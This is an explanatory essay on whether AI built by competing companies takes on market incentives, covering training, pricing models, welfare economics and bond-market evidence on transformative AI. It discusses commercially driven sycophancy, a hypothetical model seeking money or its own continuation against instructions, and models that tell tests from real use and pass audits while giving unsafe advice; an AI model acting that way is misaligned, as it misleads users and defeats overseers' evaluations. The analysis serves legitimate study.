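# Whether AI Built in Competitive Markets Takes On the Market's Incentives

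## What it would mean for AI to take on the market's incentives

Private companies build most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they compete with one another for customers, investment and staff. Some writers infer that the systems will serve the self-interest that markets reward, or even share it. Others answer that competition makes self-interested producers useful to everybody else. Economists have proved a version of this idea as a theorem with strict conditions, while Friedrich Hayek based his argument for it on the information in prices.

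Suppose a company has two versions of an assistant. A café owner pastes in her plan for a second branch and asks whether it is sound. Version A calls the plan strong and edits the prose. Version B points out that the new rent is more than the first café's profit and advises her to wait. When the company shows both answers to a sample of users, 60% prefer A's. A's users also renew their subscriptions more often. A year later, B's users have lost less money. The company sees the preferences and renewals within weeks, but it may never learn about the losses, because café owners don't generally report them.

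The case is invented, but the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complain of a similar problem in products already on sale. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), they write that major models are far more sycophantic than people are, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. They attribute this to a choice by the companies that train the models.

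A market incentive is a gain or loss in money or market share that follows from an action and so encourages or discourages it. Here the incentive favours Version A. Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what some party wants from it, so a claim of alignment needs to name the party. Version A is well aligned with the company's wish for renewals and with what the café owner would like to hear this afternoon, while Version B is aligned with her interests over the year. The renewal rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is harder to measure, which here is whether the assistant helped her. Willingness to pay is also a proxy, and sometimes a very poor one. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, by the blogger grecowansley, gives the example of the opioid OxyContin, which the manufacturer, doctors, pharmacies and consultants all had reason to keep supplying because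 patients would pay for it.

### Three readings of the claim

People who say that AI will take on the market's incentives may mean any of the following:

1. Reading 1: AI products serve what buyers and owners reward.
2. Reading 2: AI systems acquire self-interested dispositions of their own.
3. Reading 3: the economy as a whole moves toward what markets reward, whatever any single system aims at.

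Few people would dispute a weak form of Reading 1, because a product that no customer pays for and no investor backs tends to disappear. The disagreement is about whether the product the market rewards differs from the one that would serve people. Reading 1 would be supported by a record of a developer that knew about version B and shipped version A, or by a change in an assistant's behaviour after the company selling it switched from subscriptions to advertising. Developers repeatedly giving up sales for their users' sake would count against it. Café owners might also compare their experiences and move to B, in which case Reading 1 would still be true but no longer a worry.

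Version A is not evidence for Reading 2, because the model flatters users out of a habit produced by training, and the company gets the money while the model gains nothing. For Reading 2 to hold, a system would have to pursue money, influence or its own continuation without being asked, in unrelated tasks. The evidence would be stronger if it did so against instructions. A model that cheats suppliers after its user tells it to maximise profit by any means isn't sufficient evidence on its own, since it may be following a bad order. The useful evidence comes from comparisons. If self-interested behaviour increases with the amount of commercially driven training in otherwise similar models, the market is a plausible source. If the behaviour disappears when the user rewords the task, or is just as common in models from public institutions, the source is probably something else.

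Reading 3 could be true even if every AI system obeyed its user perfectly. If ten fishing fleets each have an assistant that faithfully finds them more fish, the stock collapses sooner, even though no assistant or captain aimed for that. Evidence for this reading would be outcomes that move away from what people want while buyers, voters and courts fail to correct them. Cases where a law or a new competitor did correct them would count against it. Because the world economy has no control group, the evidence has to come from history and models, and it is unlikely to be as clean as the results of an experiment on a chatbot.

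### How a model is made and sold

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

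That formula doesn't include profit, but money influences the choice of text, because the developer decides what to license, what to collect for free and which subjects to add more material on. The text is also full of people haggling, advertising and boasting about their returns, as well as people who nurse the sick without pay, and a pretrained model can imitate all of them.

The developer then trains the model further on feedback. People or other AI models compare answers and mark the better one, and automatic checks score work that has a right answer, for example by testing whether code runs. These scores and examples make up the training signal, which determines which outputs the model learns to produce more often. Commercial pressure can affect this stage much more directly than pretraining, because the developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions, and has reason to spend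 most on the skills that customers pay for. If the developer also counts customers' approval, the café owner's pleasure at version A becomes part of the score. This stage also gives a cautious developer its best chance to counter that pressure, by instructing raters to mark flattery down.

Then someone has to decide that the model is ready for release. Each extra week of testing delays the developer's sales while rivals can keep selling. After release, the developer or a business customer can still steer the model without retraining it, by placing standing instructions before each user's question. For example, a retailer can instruct its shopping helper to recommend the house brand. Of the ways to shape a model for commercial ends, this one costs the least and is the easiest to reverse.

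A developer that sells access to users is also a provider, and how it charges changes what it gains from:

- Under a subscription the user pays a flat fee, say 20 dollars a month, however much she asks. Each answer costs the provider computing time, so its best customer renews every month and asks rather little. The provider has reason to make the assistant pleasant to return to, and also reason to keep it brief.
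- Under metered use the provider bills by the amount of text that the model reads and writes. Longer answers earn more. The customers are often businesses that watch the bill and can move to a cheaper rival, which limits the padding.
- Under advertising somebody other than the user pays. Revenue rises with the time that users spend and with what they buy afterwards, and the café owner might hear about a lender before she hears about her rent.

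Some costs appear in none of these prices. If a data centre drives up electricity bills in the town around it, the neighbours help pay for conversations they had no part in. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. Schneier and Sanders address such costs when they ask that AI companies pay for the energy and environmental burden of development.

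Finally, revenue from one model pays for its successor, and developers usually start from the versions that sold well. This is a form of selection, the process by which variants that survive or get copied more often become more common. The descendants of version A can fill the market even if nobody at the company decided in favour of flattery. Some writers extend this into a full evolutionary argument about AI systems.

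### Who has held which version

The comparison between companies and runaway machines predates today's chatbots. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012) that corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. They have goals, make plans and act on them, and they keep their knowledge in databases and in employees' heads. A large corporation is also distinct from any of its members. Apple, for example, fired its founder Steve Jobs. Selection favors corporations that accumulate and protect wealth, so those are the ones that survive.

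Two science-fiction writers made the idea popular in the same month, December 2017. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from Elon Musk's scenario of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that both such a machine and corporations lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether their course is a good idea. The people who run corporations may well have insight, he argued, but capitalism presses them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides. He thought that technologists who feared superintelligence were describing their own companies, and he did not conclude that AI systems would turn greedy.

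In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk, Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". He argued that whatever a company officially exists to do, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, it must bring in revenue or it will go bust or be bought by a competitor. Every company therefore shares the goal of making money, which is as necessary to it as breathing is to a mammal. Stross described regulators as the usual way to keep companies in check and credited them with the safety of modern cars. But he said they fail when they come from the industry they regulate, or when technology moves faster than the rules.

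Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that corporations and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, and that either could know what people value and have no reason to act on it. But he argued that this likeness can't show that fears about AI are unfounded, just as the resemblance between a fusion plant and a star can't show that nobody will ever build a fusion plant.

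The same objection also works in the other direction, which matters more here. The fact that companies chase revenue is no evidence that AI models will. A company has to earn money or its creditors will close it down, whereas a model has no creditors and its developer pays for its electricity. Stross's argument therefore applies easily to developers (Reading 1), but it applies to the models themselves only if their survival depends on what they earn. Kuipers had noticed this gap, writing that a robot is designed by humans and may or may not have a survival drive.

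Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes and lectures on global catastrophic risk, holds the widest version of this view. *Aligned Economic Systems* (Owocki and Schmachtenberger, 2026) calls the global financial system a misaligned superintelligence and insists that this is not a metaphor. Its evidence is a list of things that nobody wants and nobody can stop, including climate change, the loss of coral reefs and military spending that states can't afford. This is Reading 3. The listed problems are real, but they would look the same if there were no overall optimiser, only many parties who would each lose by stopping first. It is also unclear what the system is supposed to optimise. The 2026 essay says the goal is the largest possible number of transactions, while a published summary of a 2023 conversation with Liv Boeree, *Daniel Schmachtenberger & Liv Boeree on AI, Capitalism, Misalignment &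 Moloch*, says it is the conversion of everything into capital. These are different quantities, and the claim is hard to test until its proponents settle on one.

Schmachtenberger thinks the drift can be stopped. On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification, he offered the Sabbath as a model of restraint. If some people work seven days a week, everyone else must do the same or fall behind, but a day of rest that binds the whole community removes that pressure for everyone.

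The version closest to Reading 2 comes from post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as a goal for wealthy nations. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can align AI with human values without first aligning the economy that produces it. They write that if developers build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can, in an economy devoted to endless growth, then "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal".

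O'Neill and colleagues argue for this step but do not test it, and they skip much of the training process described above. Neither the next-token penalty nor a rater's comparison of two answers contains a term for GDP. An AI could still pick up a growth goal from its training text, or an owner could assign it one. O'Neill and colleagues give an example of an assigned goal: they find disaster harder to imagine from an AI tasked with meeting everyone's needs within planetary limits than from one tasked with maximising GDP. They may be right, but in that case the growth goal comes from the assigned task, and whoever assigned it can change it. Their argument is stronger for Reading 1, where they point to companies racing for profit and dominance in markets that respond to wants shaped by advertising and to people's very unequal ability to pay.

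In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders write that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI in humanity's interest and that market incentives then co-opted each company in turn. But they distinguish technical problems from commercial ones. A model that mixes up facts has a technical fault. An assistant for doctors that works perfectly could give each doctor more time with every patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. The software would be the same in both cases, and the outcome would depend on what the managers, who are the buyers, stand to gain. Schneier and Sanders conclude that society can make its technical and economic choices independently.

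Their distinction between technical problems and market problems is unclear for sycophancy. They list it as technical, yet they explain it by developers' choosing to please users, and the most obvious motive for that choice is commercial. The training signal therefore involves both kinds of problem. Their best example of an alternative, Apertus, suggests a way to find out how much of the fault belongs to the market. Swiss public institutions built this model as a public good, using licensed data and public computers. If Apertus flattered café owners as readily as commercial models do, the profit motive could not be the whole explanation. Less flattery would be evidence that the market contributes, but it would not be conclusive, because Apertus also learned from different text.

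## How prices can turn self-interest into good collective outcomes

In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) argued that self-interest can serve other people. He observed that everybody needs the help of a great many people but has time to befriend only a few, so people get most of what they need by offering something in return rather than by relying on goodwill. The butcher, the brewer and the baker provide dinner out of regard for their own interest, so a sensible customer talks to them about their advantage rather than her needs. Exchange also leads people to specialise. A hunter who makes good bows finds that he gets more venison by trading them than by hunting, so he becomes an armourer. Smith thought that nobody had planned this specialisation or foreseen the general wealth it produced.

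Smith contrasted bargaining with flattery. A spaniel that wants food from its master's table can only fawn, and people fawn too when they have nothing else to offer. He did not discuss a case like Version A, the café owner's assistant, where flattery is part of what the customer pays for. She can taste the baker's bread the same day, but it takes a year to find out whether the assistant's advice was good. Smith argued that a seller has reason to supply what the buyer will pay for, but how far that serves the buyer depends on how well she can judge what she is buying.

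### Hayek's tin

Smith explained why strangers would serve one another, but people also have to find out what strangers need. The economist Ludwig von Mises had criticised socialism partly for its lack of incentives. Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* recounts that Mises's student Friedrich Hayek went further, arguing that even if everyone were eager to do their part, a central planner could not have the information to tell them what that part was.

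Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, conceded that a committee of experts might gather the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of local and temporary circumstances. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house came free this week. Such facts go out of date quickly and lose their detail when someone adds them up into statistics, so a planning office can't make good use of them. The people who know them have to make the decisions, and they need some way to learn how their decisions fit with everybody else's.

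Hayek used tin to show how prices meet that need:

1. Somewhere in the world, tin becomes scarcer. Either someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has failed.
2. The few people who know about this directly buy more tin or sell less of it, and the price rises.
3. Other users see the higher price. They don't know the cause and have no need to. They use less tin wherever they can do so most cheaply.
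4. Some of them switch to substitutes. The substitutes become scarcer and their prices rise in turn, which affects the substitutes for those substitutes and everything made from any of them.
5. Tens of thousands of people end up economising on tin although nobody gave an order and perhaps only a handful know what happened.

Hayek called this a marvel, a word he said he chose to shock readers out of their complacency. But his claim was fairly modest. He wrote that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that the system works less well when prices are slow to change. He was impressed that people "move in the right direction".

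### The first welfare theorem

Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published the modern proofs of the first welfare theorem in 1951. A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market while each participant takes prices as given. Under certain assumptions, the theorem holds that every competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

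Suppose a baker has 20 loaves and 4 jugs of beer, and a brewer has 4 loaves and 8 jugs. Each person's satisfaction equals loaves multiplied by jugs, so both prefer a mixture to a lot of one good. The baker starts with a satisfaction of 80 and the brewer with 32. The baker would trade up to 5 loaves per jug for a little more beer, while the brewer would trade away a little of theirs for as little as half a loaf per jug. Economists call this rate a person's marginal rate of substitution. As long as the two rates differ, both people can gain from a trade.

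Now someone proposes prices. At 1 loaf a jug, the two people together want 18 jugs, but only 12 exist. At 3 loaves a jug, they want only 10. The equilibrium price is 2 loaves a jug, at which they want exactly 12. People with these tastes spend half their wealth on each good. At the equilibrium price, the baker's 20 loaves and 4 jugs are worth 28 loaves, so he wants 14 loaves and 7 jugs. The brewer's goods are worth 20 loaves, so she wants 10 loaves and 5 jugs. He gives her 6 loaves for 3 jugs. His satisfaction rises to 98 and hers to 50, and both now value a little more beer at the same rate, 2 loaves a jug. Hayek cited this equality of rates as the mathematical condition for the best use of given resources.

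No other division would make the baker better off without making the brewer worse off. At a price of 2 loaves per jug, anything the baker likes better than his 14 loaves and 7 jugs must cost more than 28 loaves, or he would have bought it. Anything the brewer likes at least as much as her own bundle must cost at least 20. A division that satisfied both conditions would therefore cost more than 48 loaves, but all the bread and beer is worth only 24 plus 2 times 12, which is 48. The general proof uses the same sum with more people and goods, and also assumes that everyone wants a little more of something.

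The proof doesn't depend on who owned what at the start. The outcome is also efficient if the baker begins with 23 loaves and 11 jugs and the brewer with one of each. The equilibrium price is still 2, and the brewer ends the day with a loaf and a half and three quarters of a jug.

The other assumptions do more work than the short proof suggests:

- Participants take prices as given. Two people alone would haggle, so the example has to stand in for a town with many bakers and brewers. If the brewer is the only one in town and sets a price of 2.5 loaves, the baker buys just 2 jugs. Her satisfaction rises to 54 and his falls to 90. Both would gain if she sold him one more jug for 2 loaves (55 for her, 91 for him), but she won't cut the price for everybody to make that sale.
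- Markets are complete, meaning that people can trade every good they care about, for every date and circumstance. The café owner would need to be able to buy a contract today that pays her if the assistant's advice turns out badly.
- There are no externalities. If smoke from the brewery dirties a neighbour's washing, her loss appears nowhere in the sum.
- Buyers know what they are buying. If the beer is sour and the baker can't tell, his 98 includes satisfaction that he won't get.

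The market for AI assistants fails to meet at least the last three conditions, so nobody can cite the theorem as proof that the market's results are good, though they may be.

### Efficient, well informed and wise

People who defend markets often use an argument for one merit as if it supported another. The theorem supports the claim that markets are efficient where its assumptions hold. Hayek's argument supports the claim that market prices draw on what thousands of separate people know. Smith's shows that both sides of a trade expect to gain from it. None of the three shows that an outcome is wise, in the sense that people would still choose it after seeing all its consequences, including those for people who had no part in the trade.

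Prices coordinate people around what buyers will pay for, and they do so equally well whether or not it is worth having. Hayek thought it very significant that users of tin needn't know why it has become scarce. That ignorance is harmless if tin is scarce because a maker of food cans wants more of it. But if a maker of landmines wants more instead, the price rises just as much and every other user economises just as carefully.

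### Why prices cannot reveal everything

In Hayek's example, somebody already knows that tin is scarce, but often a trader would have to pay to find out. Suppose a trader spends 10,000 dollars to survey a mine and learns that it will soon run dry. If the price of tin jumps to its correct new level as soon as she places an order, everyone else gets her discovery free and she has lost 10,000 dollars. Traders who foresee this won't pay for surveys. But if nobody surveys the mine, the price contains no information about it and a survey would be very profitable, so neither situation can last.

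Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz formalized this in 1980 in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. They showed that prices can't fully reveal costly information, because if they did, nobody would have a reason to acquire it. Their model has an equilibrium only because prices also move for unrelated reasons. When the price of tin rises, other traders can't tell whether someone has surveyed a mine or a factory is restocking, so the surveyor can buy some tin before the price fully reflects what she learned. Traders then pay for surveys until the average gain just covers the cost. Prices are therefore partly informative, and more so where information is cheap.

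Hayek's original point survives this. He never claimed that prices reveal everything, and people pick up much of the knowledge he cared about at no extra cost, as when a shipper learns in the course of his ordinary work that the hold is half empty. But a stronger idea, common in finance, doesn't survive, which is that a market price already contains whatever anyone could find out. That idea is weakest for information that is expensive to learn and hard to profit from, which probably includes forecasts of what AI will do to the world over the next thirty years.

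### What interest rates imply about AI

Some economists have looked for a forecast of advanced AI in bond prices. In a January 2023 blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that if investors expected advanced AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should be high. Real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low, so they argued that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

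The reasoning starts with how people spread their spending over time. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has little reason to save either. If many people feel this way, borrowers must offer higher rates to attract lenders. In simple models the real rate is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money is useless, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people, and σ is their uncertainty about growth. The last term is negative because people who are unsure of the future save more as a precaution.

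*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines aligned transformative AI as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned AI as technology that causes human extinction. With impatience of 1%, normal growth of 2% and γ equal to 1, the real interest rate is about 3%. If savers were certain of 30% growth over the coming year, the one-year rate would be about 31%. A one-in-ten chance of such growth would raise it to about 5.3%, and a one-in-ten chance of extinction to about 14.5%. Expectations like these should be easy to see in bond prices, at least over short periods.

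Chow and colleagues checked the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to come before higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Data on inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. This is decent evidence about ordinary growth, but it involves differences of a few percentage points, so applying it to a world growing at 30% a year requires faith in the model.

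Other economists doubt that the model would hold. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings treatments that aren't yet available, for example, people may want to save for them however rich they expect to be. The effect on rates also depends on who gets the gains. Blockworks describes two papers by the economist Caleb Maresca that reach opposite conclusions. In one, people who expect machines to replace labour rush to buy a share of AI's future earnings, and interest rates rise. In the other, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. If economists can't agree whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower rates, low rates are weak evidence that investors don't expect it.

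### How bonds and shares have moved

A more direct approach is to look at how bond prices respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured the change in yields, the annual returns on US government bonds, from some weeks before each release to some weeks after. On the simple theory, faster progress in AI should raise yields, whether investors expect riches or extinction. Instead, yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

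Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the changes around the releases with those around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. For windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the random dates produced changes as large about 4% of the time. For windows of 30 days, they did so 13% of the time. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and did not change significantly around the other 13.

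That second result makes coincidence less likely, though the evidence is still thin. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Much of the fall came before the release, which might mean that news had leaked or that the fall had another cause. A stricter test, which allows for developers timing their releases in response to one another, could use only the releases up to early July 2025 and gave 8% and 15% for the two windows. But the general pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three dates and when they controlled for economic news.

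If the effect is real, the simple model implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which investors grow more hopeful about growth. AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds with poorer prospects. Rich households might save most of their gains and push up the price of safe assets. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

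They also mention another economist, Björkegren, who found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. This fits the idea that the distribution of gains matters, since open models probably spread them more widely. But the available data can't settle the question.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. With an interest rate of 5%, a share that pays $1 next year, with payments growing at 2% a year, is worth 1 / (0.05 − 0.02), or about $33. If growth doubles to 4% and γ is 2, the rule above puts the interest rate at 9%, and the share falls to $20. Extinction risk would push the price down further. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response to the model releases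 in either the S&P 500 or the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the developers.

Companies' spending may be more informative. The capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle came to 381 billion dollars in 2025, and *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts it at about 755 billion for 2026. The paper estimates that for this spending to pay off, productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7, and possibly by much more if further jumps follow. Depending on the scenario, this adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to US output by 2030. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because the expected growth comes with so much uncertainty, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

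So large bets on AI can coexist with modest bond yields. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, still covered the question of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates. Wachter and Wachter offer one possible reason, but their method assumes that the companies are investing sensibly. If each is building data centres mainly for fear of being left behind, the spending is weaker evidence of what AI will earn.

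### Pricing a catastrophe after which nobody collects

Markets usually correct a mistaken price because someone can profit by noticing the mistake. But a contract that pays a million dollars if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, since nobody would be left to spend the money. Extinction would make every other asset worthless too. If investors come to think survival is less likely, the prices of any two assets that pay out on the same future date therefore fall in the same proportion, and their relative price doesn't change. Andrews and Farboodi use this to test whether changes in the odds of extinction explain bond price movements around AI model releases. The price of ordinary government bonds relative to inflation-protected ones did change at long maturities, so within their economic model, those odds can't be the whole explanation.

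The risk of extinction could show up only in the general level of interest rates, and its effect there is surprisingly small. At a real rate of 2%, a promise of 100 dollars in 30 years sells for about 55 dollars today. If everybody came to believe there was a 50% chance of extinction before then, the promise would be worth half as much, and its yield would rise to about 4.4%. Long-term yields have moved by that much within a few years for ordinary reasons, such as a change in central-bank policy.

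Suppose one investor believes in that 50% chance while the rest of the market does not. She can borrow for 30 years and spend the money now, and if she is right she never repays it. But lenders want collateral, and if she is wrong she may be ruined. She could also borrow long-term bonds and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Even if she is right about the catastrophe, she profits from this only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to enjoy the money. She therefore has little financial reason to study extinction risk. This makes Grossman and Stiglitz's problem much worse here than it was for tin, where the surveyor could at least hope to recover her 10,000 dollars.

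Even an interest rate that perfectly reflected investors' information would be a poor guide to whether to build more powerful AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that "doom" and "bliss" look identical in asset prices. Savings would be useless if AI either killed everyone or ended scarcity, so the expectation of either outcome raises the rate. A user of tin can respond correctly to a higher price without knowing why it rose, but someone deciding whether to build a more powerful AI system needs to know which outcome investors expect. A higher interest rate would only make the data centre more expensive to finance.

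## Why markets can reward what people would not choose

The first welfare theorem depends on assumptions that the market for AI systems doesn't meet, and critics of markets can base an objection on each unmet assumption. Economists worked out most of these objections, and the replies to them, long before companies sold chatbots.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

Suppose a developer can earn $10 million by releasing an image generator, but some customers will use it to make fake intimate pictures of people without their consent, causing those people $15 million in harm. For simplicity, assume customers pay exactly what the product is worth to them. The release leaves people as a whole $5 million worse off, but the developer goes ahead because it doesn't pay for the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, uses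 this kind of imagery as its example of a market failure.

The British economist Arthur Pigou analysed such cases in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines threw sparks into the woods beside the line. He proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. To see how the tax works, suppose the developer could add a safeguard that costs 4 million dollars and cuts the harm from 15 million dollars to 3 million.

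| Rule | Profit without safeguard | Profit with safeguard | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 6 | Release without it |
| Tax equal to the harm | −5 | 3 | Release with it |
| Liability, victims recover a fifth of their losses | 7 | 5.4 | Release without it |

Under the tax, the release still goes ahead, but the safeguard becomes worth buying, and the overall result changes from a loss of 5 million to a gain of 3 million. Liability would do the same if victims recovered all their losses in court. In this example, the developer adds the safeguard only if it has to pay for more than a third of the harm, which may be a lot to expect. Bengio and colleagues note that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so if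 a disaster would already bankrupt it, the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to prevent one a hundred times worse. Compulsory insurance helps only up to what the insurer can pay.

Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), considered what would happen if the parties could bargain. The safeguard saves the victims 12 million dollars and costs the developer 4 million, so they could pay the developer 5 million to add it, and both sides would gain. If the victims instead had a legal right to forbid the release, the developer would add the safeguard and pay them at least 3 million for permission. The law determines who pays whom, but the developer adds the safeguard in both cases.

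Bargaining works only if the people affected can find one another, know what they stand to lose and make a contract cheaply. People don't know they will be victims of fake pictures until the pictures exist. If 15 million people each stood to lose a dollar, each would prefer to let the others pay. If each had a veto, the last to sign could demand most of the gain. Coase knew that the costs of bargaining often prevent a deal, and he wanted economists to compare the cost of each possible arrangement, including doing nothing.

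### Safety that buyers cannot see

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. In a version of his example, used cars are worth anywhere from 0 to 2,000 dollars to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50 percent more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers can't tell a good one from a bad one. At a price of 1,000 dollars, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of 500 dollars to their owners and 750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1,000. If the price drops to 750, the owners of the better cars withdraw and the average falls again. At any price, the cars on offer are worth on average only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so none are sold.

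Safety in AI can disappear in a similar way. Suppose a careful model costs 12 dollars per customer to supply and is worth 20 to the customer, while a careless one costs 8 and is worth 10. If customers can't tell them apart, both models sell at the same price, and a developer makes 4 dollars more per customer by supplying the careless one. Customers who realise this won't pay more than 10 dollars, and at that price the careful model loses money.

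People still buy used cars, and Akerlof discussed guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for a good seller to stand out. If an inspection costing 3 dollars per customer could prove that a model was careful, the developer could charge up to 20 dollars for something that cost it 15. But reputation works only if customers notice a fault and know who was responsible, and the café owner may never connect her failing second branch with her assistant's praise. Inspectors can also have incentives to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers.

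AI differs from used cars in that much of its quality is hidden from the seller too. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know things that outsiders don't, such as what data they trained on and what safety problems they met. But available tests don't reliably find dangerous capabilities before release, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. In one study they describe, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. An auditor relying on those tests would have passed the warm models. A careful developer might also hesitate to guarantee a quality it can't measure.

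### Demand that comes with money

In the example of the baker and the brewer, the market was efficient even though one of them ended the day with almost nothing. Unequal wealth also affects which products exist. Suppose a company has enough engineers to build only one of two AI tutors. It could sell the first to 2,000 wealthy families for 1,000 dollars each, or the second to 500,000 poor families for 3 dollars each. The company builds the first because it would bring in 2 million dollars instead of 1.5 million. The poor families may want a tutor much more, but the company's revenue depends on what they can pay.

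One reply is to give poor families more money and let them choose the tutor. Another is that software costs little to copy, so a company that has built something for the rich can often sell it cheaply to everybody else. The fast spread of AI gives this second reply some support. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading systems every week. But they also report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Income is an obvious reason, though poor internet access and models that work badly in local languages could produce the same pattern.

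People who aren't born yet can't pay for anything, so their interests affect markets only if someone alive today cares about them or can make money by serving them. For example, a landowner of 70 may plant oaks because she can sell the young wood to a buyer who will later resell it, so the price she gets reflects what people will pay for timber after her death. Nobody can own and resell a future without AI disasters in this way. Benefits are also worth less today the further away they are. At an interest rate of 5%, a benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $7,600 now.

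### Wants that sellers help to create

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argued that sellers help create the wants they satisfy. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, he wrote, we should applaud the effort to supply them. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and making the goods stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith thought that rich societies were in this position, because people want what their neighbours have and advertisers work to create new wants. Hungry people don't need to be told that they want food, so he reasoned that a want can't be very urgent if advertising has to create it. He concluded that more production may leave people no better off.

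In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, probably all except food, shelter and sex, but he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Literature has value, he argued, even though nobody wanted novels before they existed and he learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. He also denied that producers decide what people want, because producers compete to persuade customers, who can choose among all their offers. Even if each customer heard from only one producer, he thought the example of other customers would soon offset the harm.

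Hayek was right about novels, but whether people still endorse a want after they see what satisfying it has done may be a better test than where the want came from. George Akerlof and Robert Shiller's *Phishing for Phools* (2015) describes markets in which people's wants fail that test. Shoppers at a supermarket join the shortest checkout queue until no queue is much shorter than the rest. Similarly, if exploiting a human weakness offers an unusual profit, somebody will set up a business to do it. A casino owner who refuses to install the most addictive slot machines loses gamblers to one who installs them. Competition doesn't protect gamblers here, because the casinos are competing to exploit their weakness.

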